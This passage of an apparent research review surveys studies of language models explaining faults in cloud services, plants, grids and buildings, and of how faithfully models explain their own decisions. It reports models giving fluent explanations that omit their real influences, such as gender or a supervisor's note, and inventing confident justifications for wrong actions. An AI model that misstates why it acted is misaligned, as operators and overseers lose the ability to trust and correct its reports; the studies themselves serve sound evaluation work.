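An untested link between events is the most direct threat to a causal explanation. Suppose the order service and the checkout page both slow down at noon. If a model's explanation is "orders slowed checkout" but it hasn't examined the requests between them, the evidence is only that both slowed down, and the causal link is an assumption. The explanation may be right, since checkout depends on orders, but both could also be waiting for the same database.

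A model that misreads the data can reverse cause and effect. A trace may contain a slow request from checkout to orders, recorded by checkout. The delay could have arisen in the order service, in the network, or in checkout before it sent the request. If the model attributes the record to the wrong service, it names the affected service as the cause. A lack of error messages can also mislead the model, because a crashed service doesn't write any.

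Sonnet's percentages look worse in places because it had half as many wrong diagnoses. It misread the meaning of data in 43 runs, compared with 64 for Qwen, and left a link untested in 27, compared with 71. But it invented states in more runs than Qwen, 41 compared with 21. Lu and colleagues describe Sonnet as better at forming new hypotheses from the evidence but prone to overreach when doing so. The count of invented states depends on a list of permitted states that came with the task, and they left this failure out of a later comparison because the frameworks' different constraints ruled out a fair comparison.

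In that later comparison they also coded correct diagnoses, using 57 failures of another application, six frameworks, and two models, Qwen and a third model, Doubao. Wrong diagnoses contained an average of 3.29 different reasoning failures, and correct ones 0.71. Of all 684 runs, correct and incorrect, 57.3 percent contained untested links but only 11.8 percent contained misread meanings. The kinds of reasoning failure therefore carry over to another application better than their frequencies do.

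In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a storage node had a slow disk, and the only visible effect was slower requests elsewhere. The agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never examined the storage. An engineer who followed that diagnosis would have worked on the advertising service while the disk continued to slow requests.

Two other teams compiled their own lists of failures. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 335 failures in the original OpenRCA benchmark, which come from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. The models had to give the component, the time and the reason, and they got everything right in 3.9 to 12.5 percent of cases. Another model answered yes-or-no questions about each of the 1,675 runs, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the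 cause, and people checked the classifications.

The most common problem, in 71.2 percent of runs, was that the agent gave a coherent account of the data that didn't match the values. In 63.9 percent, it skipped relevant components or measurements, sometimes whole categories such as everything about the network. In 39.9 percent, it mistook a symptom for the cause, typically by stopping at the first anomaly it found.

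Riddell and colleagues list 16 reasoning failures. Seven are general, such as citing an alert that doesn't exist or putting an effect before its cause. Four are specific to diagnosis, including blaming the component that reported a problem instead of its source. Five concern how the investigation is run, such as repeating a step without progress. To build the list, the researchers noted every recurring problem they saw in 30 outputs, then revised it over seven rounds. In each round, a person and a language model labelled 20 new outputs in parallel. GPT-5 then applied the finished list to 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its labelled runs, with a kappa of 0.92.

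An average run contained about five of these failures. Runs in which the model fixed on one hypothesis too early, stalled, selected evidence arbitrarily or ignored contrary results were right less often, by at least 15 percentage points in each case. These are correlations and can mislead. For example, runs in which a model blamed the reporting component were right more often. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which counted a run as right if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as containing the failure if any of them did. Models often produced the failure while adding a second or third hypothesis only because the task required one.

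The three lists use different names and count different things, so their percentages can't be compared. But all three include symptoms taken for causes, early guesses or first findings accepted too readily, and claims that go beyond the data. The last matters most for explanations, because an operator who reads a fluent account of measurements has no reason to suspect that the measurements show something else.

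### When the data mislead

A model's wrong diagnosis may come from ambiguous data rather than bad reasoning. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to separate the two. They had GPT-5.2 diagnose 70 OpenRCA failures from one installation of the online market. Then they gave the model the correct answer to each and asked it to build a chain of evidence to that answer. They classified the original error as a reasoning gap if the model could do this, and as data ambiguity if no available source contained the necessary signal.

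The faulty component had abnormal measurements in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 some of them fell within a minute of the true start of the fault. The *reason*, meaning the type of fault, was most often ambiguous. In an example from *Cloud-OpsBench*, an overloaded processor may result from outside load or from a defect in the program, and the metrics can look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

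The method undercounts ambiguity, as Gopal and Krishnan point out. A model given the correct answer can build a chain of reasoning to it even when the data would support three other answers equally well, and the method counts this as a reasoning gap. The study therefore doesn't establish that most errors come from bad reasoning, or that most come from bad data. Two engineers who checked a sample of 30 judgements agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, but they had also seen the correct answers.

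In an experiment on a second installation of the same market, Gopal and Krishnan tested a rule in the agent's instructions that the component with the earliest anomaly is probably the cause, since causes precede effects. With this rule, 53 percent of the start times the agent gave fell on the edge of the 30-minute window of data, where no fault in the benchmark can begin. When they deleted the rule, the share fell to 15 percent, the typical error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34, and the number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 78.

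They attribute this to anomalies left over from the previous fault, which often appear in the first minutes of a window. They did not test this explanation, and they compared the versions using a single run of each. If the explanation is right, the agent was reasoning properly from a record that began in the middle of another incident, and an on-call engineer could be misled in the same way.

Extra data can also make results worse. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts from traces, the share of valid paths rose by up to 28 percentage points. The models had focused on calls between services and missed other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

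Knowledge of the particular system helped more than general advice. Gopal and Krishnan used their audit of the first installation to derive rules about which measurements distinguish which faults. On the second installation, which has the same structure, these rules raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 28 out of 78. Kim and colleagues warned an agent about common mistakes and, separately, made it state a hypothesis for each category of measurement. The hypotheses broadened its search, but the agent misread what it found about as often as before. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompts can't fix this failure. Gopal and Krishnan's results suggest a narrower conclusion, that a prompt has to contain facts about what the measurements mean in the particular system. Neither team tested the other's approach on its own failures, so the difference may also be due to the models or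 the agents.

### What injected faults leave out

An injected fault has a clear beginning and usually a single source. Riddell and colleagues used only single faults, and acknowledge that simultaneous faults would produce overlapping alerts that would first have to be separated. The newer OpenRCA set includes double faults, but these are still two separate faults that researchers injected. A test with one injected fault can't show whether a model would report both the configuration change and its global rollout, or only the change, in an incident like Gmail's late deliveries.

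The selection of cases also favours diagnosable failures. *Cloud-OpsBench* rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because their symptoms were unstable or impossible to diagnose. The published OpenRCA set excludes failures whose causal graph contains a loop. Loops are common in overloaded systems, because when a service slows down, its users resend their requests and slow it further. Repairing the original fault may not end the overload, so an explanation of such a failure has to include the loop. The OpenRCA set can't measure whether models' explanations include it.

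In other respects the tests are harder than an on-call engineer's work. Gopal and Krishnan note that OpenRCA has no documentation of what is normal in its systems, whereas an engineer usually knows the service and can ask a colleague what changed. It isn't clear whether the tests are easier or harder overall, so 76.0 percent is not an estimate of how often a model would name a true cause in a company's own service.

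The studies are also not fully independent. Riddell, Kim and Gopal all used the original OpenRCA data. Lu's and Fang's teams share several members, and both relied heavily on Train-Ticket, which is also one of the two applications in *Cloud-OpsBench*. These applications are public, and Lu and colleagues warn that they may have appeared in models' training data. This would affect the accuracy figures more than the comparisons between frameworks that use the same model.

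### Whether better models close the gap

Better models name the cause more often. In 2025 Fang and colleagues tested 11 published diagnosis methods on the full set of Train-Ticket failures, and the best ranked the right service first in 37 percent of cases. On a sample of the same failures, Lu and colleagues' ThinkDepth.ai agent reached 79.2 percent accuracy with Qwen and 90.0 percent with Sonnet. Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.5 percent when the fault was two steps from the symptom to 57.1 percent when it was five steps away, while Sonnet's fell only from 88.2 to 85.7 percent.

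Among correct diagnoses, the paths were barely better with Sonnet (average Edge F1 of 0.67) than with Qwen (0.66). Over all diagnoses, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.64, mostly because fewer diagnoses were wrong. Comparing only correct diagnoses puts Sonnet at a slight disadvantage, because its correct diagnoses include failures that Qwen got wrong, and the paths of those failures were probably harder to reconstruct. Even so, an operator who switched to Sonnet would have been given the right service more often, but with a path about as incomplete as before.

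Accuracy is also a poor guide to how thoroughly a model investigates. On the *Cloud-OpsBench* shop, GPT-5 was right in 68 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 67 percent, but GPT-5 gathered complete evidence in 39 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for Gemini.

Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design for the most common failures, because all five of their models misread data in a similar share of runs, from 66.9 to 79.5 percent. Their experiment alone can't establish this, since all five models used the same design, and the failures could equally come from a weakness common to language models. Lu and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. The same model was right almost twice as often in the best framework as in the worst, and the mix of failures differed less between two models in the same framework than between frameworks. But the design is not the only limit,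 since changing the model in a good framework raised accuracy by another 10.8 percentage points.

Some faults were too hard for nearly every model. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 was right on 88 percent of the easy Train-Ticket faults and 89 percent of the medium ones, but on none of the hard ones, which include network delays that leave every component looking healthy. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the hard faults, with 29 percent right. Developers have since released stronger models than those Lu and colleagues or *Cloud-OpsBench* tested, and these would probably name the cause more often. It is harder to predict whether they would also get the links in the causal path right, because the evidence that path accuracy lags behind accuracy on causes comes mainly from one comparison of two models in one framework.

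## Explanations of plants, power grids and buildings

Faults in a plant, a power grid or a building spread through heat, pressure and electric current. This makes their causes harder to trace than in a cloud application, where faults spread mostly through calls between programs. An effect may appear hours after its cause, and automatic controllers can hide it by responding to it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays normal, so the only symptom is a valve that is more open than usual. Operators see all this through sensors, which may also be faulty.

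When a power grid operator disconnects a line, its current shifts onto many other lines at once, and only a calculation of the whole network shows the result. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, had GPT-4.1 mini choose lines to disconnect after a utility had shut off others to prevent wildfires. In half of the scenarios, the standard calculation of voltages and flows found no solution for the model's plan. Training the model on optimised plans cut this to less than 10 percent. They tested plans rather than explanations, but an explanation such as "disconnecting this line relieves that one" can sound right even when the grid could not run that way.

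Few tests on physical systems grade the explanations themselves. Most score only the fault or action named, so they provide indirect evidence about the explanations an operator would read.

### Reversed effects

The most basic causal error is to get the direction of an effect wrong. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in the explanations of five language models that they used to control the temperature in a box with a heater and a fan. Every minute, the model received the current, target and outside temperatures. It then set the heater's power, switched the fan on or off, and gave its reasons.

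One equation describes the box:

dT/dt = H / (ρVC) − F(T − T_out) / V

The left side is how fast the inside temperature T changes. H is the heater's power, F is the airflow from the fan, V is the volume of the box, ρ and C are the density and heat capacity of air, and T_out is the outside temperature. The heater always warms the box, and the fan cools it whenever the inside is warmer than the outside, as it was in nearly all the published examples.

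The models' instructions stated that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, still turned the heater off and the fan on when the box was at 23.6°C and the target was 26.8°C, and explained that the fan was needed to increase the temperature. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, set the heater to full power "to reduce temperature" when the box was five degrees too warm.

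In another case, the box was exactly at its target. Phi-4 Mini explained that no action was needed, but switched on the fan. The explanation is a reasonable description of the box, but it can't be the reason for the action.

Østensen and colleagues graded the explanations on five qualities: whether the effects ran in the right direction, whether the reasons matched the action, how deep the reasoning went, whether it formed a single account, and whether it considered how the temperature would change. Gemma consistently reversed effects, and Phi-4 Mini occasionally did. The two largest models, Qwen 3 (14 billion parameters) and GPT-4o, always gave reasons that matched their actions, and GPT-4o most often considered future temperatures. The researchers relied on their own qualitative judgement and left quantitative measures to future work, so the study ranks the models but does not report error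 rates.

An explanation that matches the action can still be wrong about the action's effect on the box. In one example, when the box was at its target temperature, GPT-4o set the heater to half power with the fan off and explained that this would maintain the temperature. The study's simulator predicted that those settings would warm the box by 0.13°C a minute. The simulator assumes that no heat escapes through the walls, so half power might hold a real box steady, but GPT-4o's explanation doesn't mention heat loss.

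Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, heated the box only once it was already too cold, so the temperature ran 15 to 20 minutes behind the target. One of its explanations was that it was heating to reduce the temperature deficit. This was true, and similar explanations could be true at every step, but an operator could read them all without learning that the temperature always lagged because Mistral did not look ahead. An explanation of a controller that does look ahead, such as the one in the greenhouse, has to mention the forecast.

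Østensen and colleagues also let the two largest models test action sequences on the simulator before choosing one. Qwen's control became smoother, and its explanations could justify full heating as the option that had reduced the error most among those tested. An operator can check this reason by running the simulator again.

Models that controlled the box well generally gave better explanations, but good control doesn't prove understanding. For example, Phi-4 Mini controlled the box better when it had to use the fan as little as possible. Østensen and colleagues think this was because leaving the fan off made the task simpler.

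### Faults that look alike

One hard task for an operator is to work out from a set of readings which part of a system has changed. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tested whether models could do this on three simulated mechanical systems, including a bouncing ball. In some runs, one property, such as the ball's mass or the strength of gravity, changed partway through. The models received noisy measurements and had to name the property that had changed, if any.

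With a description of the system and a few solved examples, GPT-5.5 was right in 93 percent of runs when noise was low and 83 percent when noise was four times as high. Removing the description and the names of the measurements lowered its accuracy at high noise to 51 percent. The same change lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 56 to 31 percent. Guessing would score about 19 percent. Removing the solved examples did not lower accuracy. These results agree with Gopal and Krishnan's finding that, in cloud software, facts about the particular system helped more than general advice.

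Some changes can't be identified from the data. A two-kilogram ball at rest presses on the ground with a force equal to its mass times gravity, about 20 newtons, and doubling either its mass or gravity would raise it to about 40. Changing the ball's bounciness after its last bounce doesn't affect the data. Bendinelli and colleagues removed runs with such changes as far as they could, which makes the test fair, so it doesn't measure whether a model reports that two causes fit equally well.

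*Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which describes a system for organising knowledge about faults in building ventilation, gives the example of an air-handling unit whose pressure sensor reads too low. The controller responds to the false reading by speeding up the fan, which uses more electricity. The fan speed, fan power and cooling valve position then look much as they would if the outdoor-air damper were stuck too far open. An explanation that mentions only the damper may send a technician to the wrong part. If it includes both possible causes, the technician knows to compare the sensor with a second gauge.

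Models may also explain faults that don't exist. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, simulated a building's cooling system with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. Every simulated hour, a model had to decide whether the latest data were anomalous and, if so, explain why. Using summary statistics, the small model GPT-4.1 nano caught 99 percent of the anomalous hours, but only 73 percent of its alarms and 73 percent of its decisions overall were correct. These figures imply that it also raised an alarm in most of the normal hours. An operator would have received an explanation with each of those false alarms.

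### False readings

Small language models are bad at telling process faults from sensor faults. Klymenko's detection programs decide whether the process, the instrument or the data path is at fault. Klymenko also asked four language models to make that decision. Given the same evidence as the programs, the best model was right in 59 percent of incidents, while the programs were right in 90 percent. A model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with three billion.

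When given only the raw readings, two of the models attributed 258 and 259 of the 260 incidents to a faulty instrument. They therefore got almost all the real instrument faults right, and would have scored very well on a test that contained only such faults. In a plant, they would also have reported a broken sensor to the operator when a tank was really overflowing.

The problem is different for a narrator, which only puts another program's decision into words, because that program may already have accepted the false reading. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this with a program that follows electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The program keeps an estimate of demand and moves it part of the way towards each new hourly reading. At each step, a language model received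 the old and new estimates, the reading, the forecast, the gap between supply and demand, and the action. It then wrote one sentence explaining the action to an operator. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini.

For ten steps in a row, the researchers added 600 megawatts (MW) to every reading, as an attacker or a faulty meter might. The program's estimate drifted upwards by as much as 490 MW, about 0.9 percent of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned a discrepancy, doubt about the reading or a need to check it. At the last step, the true demand was 52,180 MW and the reading was 52,780 MW. GPT-4o described the program's decision to increase generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

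This explanation is faithful to the decision, since the program did respond to the reading, but it misdescribes the system because 600 MW of the reported demand did not exist.

However, the models may have had little to notice. By the last step, the program's estimate had risen to 52,640 MW, so the reading was only 140 MW above it, less than the program's average error of 403 MW in normal operation. The models also saw only one step at a time, so they couldn't see the drift build up. An engineer with the same information might not have noticed anything either.

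Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one size of shift and didn't compare the language models with a simple statistical detector. If a detector had caught the shift, that would point to a weakness in the models, while a miss would suggest that the shift was too small for anyone to notice. Either way, an operator can't conclude that the sensors are working just because the model doesn't mention a fault. Raval and colleagues suggest giving the model a second, independent estimate of demand or a longer history, but they tested neither.

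### Good reasons for wrong actions

In another experiment, Raval and colleagues left the readings unchanged and picked out steps at which the program had chosen badly. They counted an action as wrong if it moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and an action in the other direction scored higher in the program's own calculation. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. With so few cases, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

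The figures in these explanations were correct, but the reasons were guesses worded as facts. The models typically presented the wrong action as a way to limit costs, smooth out demand or follow the forecast. The record they received contained neither costs nor the program's ratings of the alternatives, so they could not determine why the program had preferred a worse action. "Cooling saves energy" in the greenhouse would be the same kind of error.

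A check that compares only the numbers would pass such an explanation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on language models in electricity grids, defines faithfulness as the share of numbers in a report that match the verified output of a tool:

Faithfulness = matching numbers / all numbers in the report

The tutorial uses this formula alongside separate measures of correctness. On its own, the formula gives a perfect score to a justification of a wrong action if every megawatt figure is right. It can also miss a number that is given the wrong meaning. Two of the explanations Klymenko examined said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds. That number was in the data, but it was the time between the first alarm and the detection program's decision.

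The figure of 80 to 95 percent needs several qualifications, most of which Raval and colleagues make themselves. The prompt asked the model to explain why the program chose the action, which presumes there was a good reason, and told it to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. One can object that the models did what they were told. Raval and colleagues reply that real deployments use prompts like this one, which is a fair reply if the question is what operators would read. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models could have recognised the wrong actions if asked, because Raval and colleagues did not try a prompt asking whether the action was justified.

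The sample is also weak. All the cases come from a period of about eight days, and the records don't show how the researchers picked them. The researchers wrote down the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. No action changed generation by more than 5 MW on a grid of about 50,000 MW, so none of them could have caused a problem. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more critical.

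Raval and colleagues expect the explanations would mislead people because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends. No operators took part in their study, so the results concern only the text.

### Overriding a correct diagnosis

Plants already have programs that diagnose some faults better than language models do. A company might therefore let a language model combine such a program's output with other evidence and give the operator a final diagnosis. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether this works. This study is separate from the cloud experiments of Kim, Park and colleagues.

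The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare fault detection methods. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) describes the plant's five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. The plant recycles material, so a disturbance can travel around the loop back to where it started.

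Kim gave seven current models a numerical summary of 52 process variables from each of 150 runs, along with a description of the plant and the possible faults. The models had to choose between five faults and normal operation. Each model first made a diagnosis alone, then another with the output of a conventional statistical classifier added to the prompt.

| Diagnosis by | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
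| Language models with the classifier's output | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Ideal choice between model and classifier in each case | 92.8% |

The classifier's output helped the models, but an operator would have done better to read it directly. The last row shows how much the combination could have gained. That figure is probably higher than it would be for a typical diagnostic program, because Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made enough errors to study.

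Most of the loss came from the model ignoring correct output from the classifier. The final diagnosis was still wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the model on its own was wrong. The model gave up its correct diagnosis in 15 of the 99 cases where only it was right. Kim also repeated each original prompt without the classifier's output, to check that the changes were not just random variation.

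The models differed widely in how they responded to the classifier. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 percent of the classifier's corrections, but it also abandoned nine of its 12 correct diagnoses when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which was already as accurate as the classifier, kept all 15 of its correct diagnoses in those cases but accepted none of the classifier's 15 corrections. An operator couldn't assume that a new model would treat the classifier as the old one had.

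Instructions changed the kind of error the models made but did not eliminate errors. When Kim told the models to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better, they gave up only six correct diagnoses but missed 161 corrections. When Kim also showed them their own earlier answer, they gave up none but missed 215, and accuracy fell to 72.2 percent. Kim also tested four of the models with more reasoning effort. Their accuracy alone rose by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no clear sign that they combined the two sources any better.

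The prompt introduced the classifier's diagnosis as a prior, or starting assumption, and stated that it was not physical evidence. Kim acknowledges that this wording may have encouraged the models to discount the diagnosis.

Kim scored only the diagnoses, so the study contains no explanations to grade. But if a model had explained its final answer in those 140 cases, it would have given the operator reasons for the wrong fault even though the right one was in its prompt. The scores also can't show whether the models could trace how disturbances travel around the plant's loop, because a model can recognise a fault from its pattern of readings alone.

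In another test, on the vibrations of rolling bearings, Kim found that evidence linked to the physics made models harder to mislead. A crack in a bearing's outer ring produces vibrations at a frequency that depends on the bearing's dimensions and speed (107 cycles per second in one case). Some prompts contained only a general summary of the vibrations, while others gave these characteristic frequencies and the faults they indicate. Kim then added a false diagnosis to cases that the models could solve with either kind of prompt. The models abandoned their correct answers 25 percentage points less often, on average, when they had the frequencies.

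When Kim grouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by section of the plant, without adding physical information, the models were no less likely to accept a false diagnosis.

### Right answers on the wrong evidence

As in the cloud tests, high accuracy in naming faults is little evidence of sound reasoning about them. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In one, additional training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a standard set of air-handling unit faults from 29.5 percent to nearly 100 percent. Neubauer and colleagues warn that such a model may still reason unreliably about causes. The fine-tuned model also needed separate training for other equipment, such as chillers, which suggests it had not learned the general physics of cooling.

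They also report that the same model, run again on the same question, can give a different answer or a plausible but incorrect explanation. Most of the studies they reviewed ran each test only once and so probably overestimate how reliable the models are. An operator may therefore see the explanation of a fault change from one reading to the next even though nothing in the building has changed.

*Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (Zhao, Yue and Wang, 2026) tests what a model's answers depend on by removing part of the evidence and checking whether the answers change. The study used three small models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, on two standard test grids. The models received the grid's layout, electrical measurements and a written description of the incident. Their tasks included identifying a change in the grid's connections and finding the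 bottleneck.

The models relied on the physical evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, their performance fell by an average of 0.55 without the layout and 0.46 without the measurements. On tasks where the written description offered a shortcut to the answer, removing the description lowered performance by 0.06. The models were therefore taking some answers from text that engineers would not count as evidence for those tasks.

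When the description contradicted the physical evidence, removing it made almost no difference on average, but the effect varied between models and grids, and some combinations performed better without it. This matters in a control room because the first written report of an incident is often incomplete or wrong. A model that repeats the report's conclusion appears to the operator to confirm it independently, even though the model's answer is based on the same report.

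## Reasons a language model gives for its own decisions

When a language model chooses the operational step, its explanation has to be faithful to its own decision as well as to the plant. There is no controller's log to compare the explanation with, so researchers change the model's input and see whether its decision changes.

Suppose the pressure is rising in a distillation column. A model reads the measurements and the shift log and recommends reducing the feed "because cooling-water flow to the condenser has halved". When an engineer reruns the incident with the flow reading changed to normal, the model no longer recommends the reduction, so the low reading was a real reason for its decision. But the flow meter has failed. The water is flowing normally, and a blocked vent is raising the pressure. The explanation is wrong about the plant, but the operator can still use it to identify which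 reading to check.

On another day the flow really has halved, and the model gives the same advice for the same stated reason. This time, the model still gives that advice when the engineer sets the flow reading back to normal. It drops the recommendation only when the engineer deletes a line in the shift log where a supervisor wrote that the feed should come down. The explanation describes the plant correctly, but it isn't why the model recommended the step. Although the advice is good that day, the next time the supervisor is mistaken, the model may repeat the mistake and give a physical reason for it.

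The two explanations have identical wording, and only the re-runs distinguish them. The main tests of self-explanations are larger versions of these re-runs. Researchers have mostly run them on exam questions, everyday reasoning and records about people, so the error rates they found may not apply in a control room.

### Influence and mention

The simplest test inserts one factor into the model's input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". Asked why Jordan did this, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The tester then inserts the word "secretly", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Nothing else has changed, so the insertion caused the new answer. A faithful explanation of that answer should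 therefore mention the secrecy.

Each such trial gives two yes-or-no results. *Influence* is whether the insertion changed the decision, and *mention* is whether the explanation refers to it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), by Siegel and colleagues, scores a model by the correlation between the two over many trials. Suppose an engineer adds a supervisor's opinion to 20 incidents, with these results:

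| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the recommendation | a = 8 | b = 2 |
| Did not change it | c = 4 | d = 6 |

The correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which here is (48 − 8) / √(10 × 10 × 12 × 8) = 0.41. A score of 1 would mean that the model mentioned the opinion exactly when it mattered, and 0 that mention and influence were unrelated.

Some older tests use only the top row and would give this model 80 percent. A model that mentioned every fact in its input would get 100 percent on such a test, although an operator could not tell from its explanations which facts mattered. It would gain nothing on φ, because it would mention facts whether or not they influenced its decisions.

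The score's accuracy depends on how testers detect a mention. Cheah and colleagues search for the inserted word and its variants, which misses paraphrases and can also credit nonsensical explanations. In one of their examples, the model has to say what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option made the model switch to another, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained this choice by writing that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation counted as faithful because it contained the word, even though it contradicts the answer.

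### The effect of whole concepts

Operators think in terms of conditions, such as a loss of cooling, rather than single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test explanations at this level. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test then answered every version 50 times, since its answers vary from run to run. The effect of a concept C in a question x is

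CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x))

where c′ stands for each alternative value of the concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives each answer equally often in both versions and grows as the frequencies move apart.

In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 percent of runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 percent. Putting these percentages directly into the formula gives gender an effect of 0.42. The model's explanations cited age, traits and skills, and none mentioned gender.

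Matton and colleagues also measure how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on questions designed to expose social bias and 0.50 on medical exam questions. GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. These scores are very uncertain because each task had only 30 questions. GPT-4o's score on the social bias questions, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

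The individual cases are more informative than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. Yet when the incomes were left out, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The question was just as ambiguous without the incomes, so mentioning them must have contributed to the refusal. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training was responsible. Similarly, if a model in a plant declined to recommend a restart because the log contained the word "explosive" but cited insufficient data, the operator would collect more data without changing the model's answer.

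In one medical question, Claude had to choose a treatment for a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival (she was alert) had the largest effect on the choice (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness scores, but its explanations omitted the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, so a model's higher score doesn't necessarily mean its errors are less harmful. Matton and colleagues argue that users should know which influences a model's explanations omit. For example, if a plant learned that its model relied on shift notes without mentioning them, it could remove the notes from the model's input.

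Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble with correlated concepts. This would matter in a plant, where temperature and pressure often rise together. Changing only one reading may produce a description of a state the plant can't be in, and the model's answer to it may reveal little about its normal decisions.

### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. A model first makes a decision and explains it, for example that a patient has heart disease. The researchers then pick a second, real patient whose record differs in at most two features, such as age. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the first decision and both records and predicts the second decision, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is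 the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. For every model, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 0.11 to 0.37. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

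Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the vehicle continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the vehicle swerve into the men.

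Most failures of this kind did not involve gender or race. In questions about people's incomes, failures were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information. Matton and colleagues found more hidden bias, but one of their two tasks was designed to elicit it.

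The readers in this study were programs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the second question. An explanation can help readers predict a model's behavior without giving the real reason for it. If supervisors write notes asking for a lower feed only when the cooling flow is low, the explanation "the flow has halved" helps a reader predict the model's advice well, even though the supervisor's note causes that advice.

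An operator could ask the model what change would have altered its recommendation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such answers by making the model's proposed edit and checking whether its decision flips. It also checks how small the edit is, since rewriting the whole incident would flip most decisions without explaining them.

### Training models to disclose influences

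Cheah and colleagues tried to improve explanations by training on the influence and mention test itself. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, each with eight billion parameters. They rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its decision or left out one that had not. Some insertions were random words, and others were opinions, such as that the user's teacher believed the answer was C. The table gives the correlation φ before and after training on each kind of insertion, first for new questions of a type seen in training and then for other types of task.

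| Insertion | Model | Before | After | After, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen 3 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
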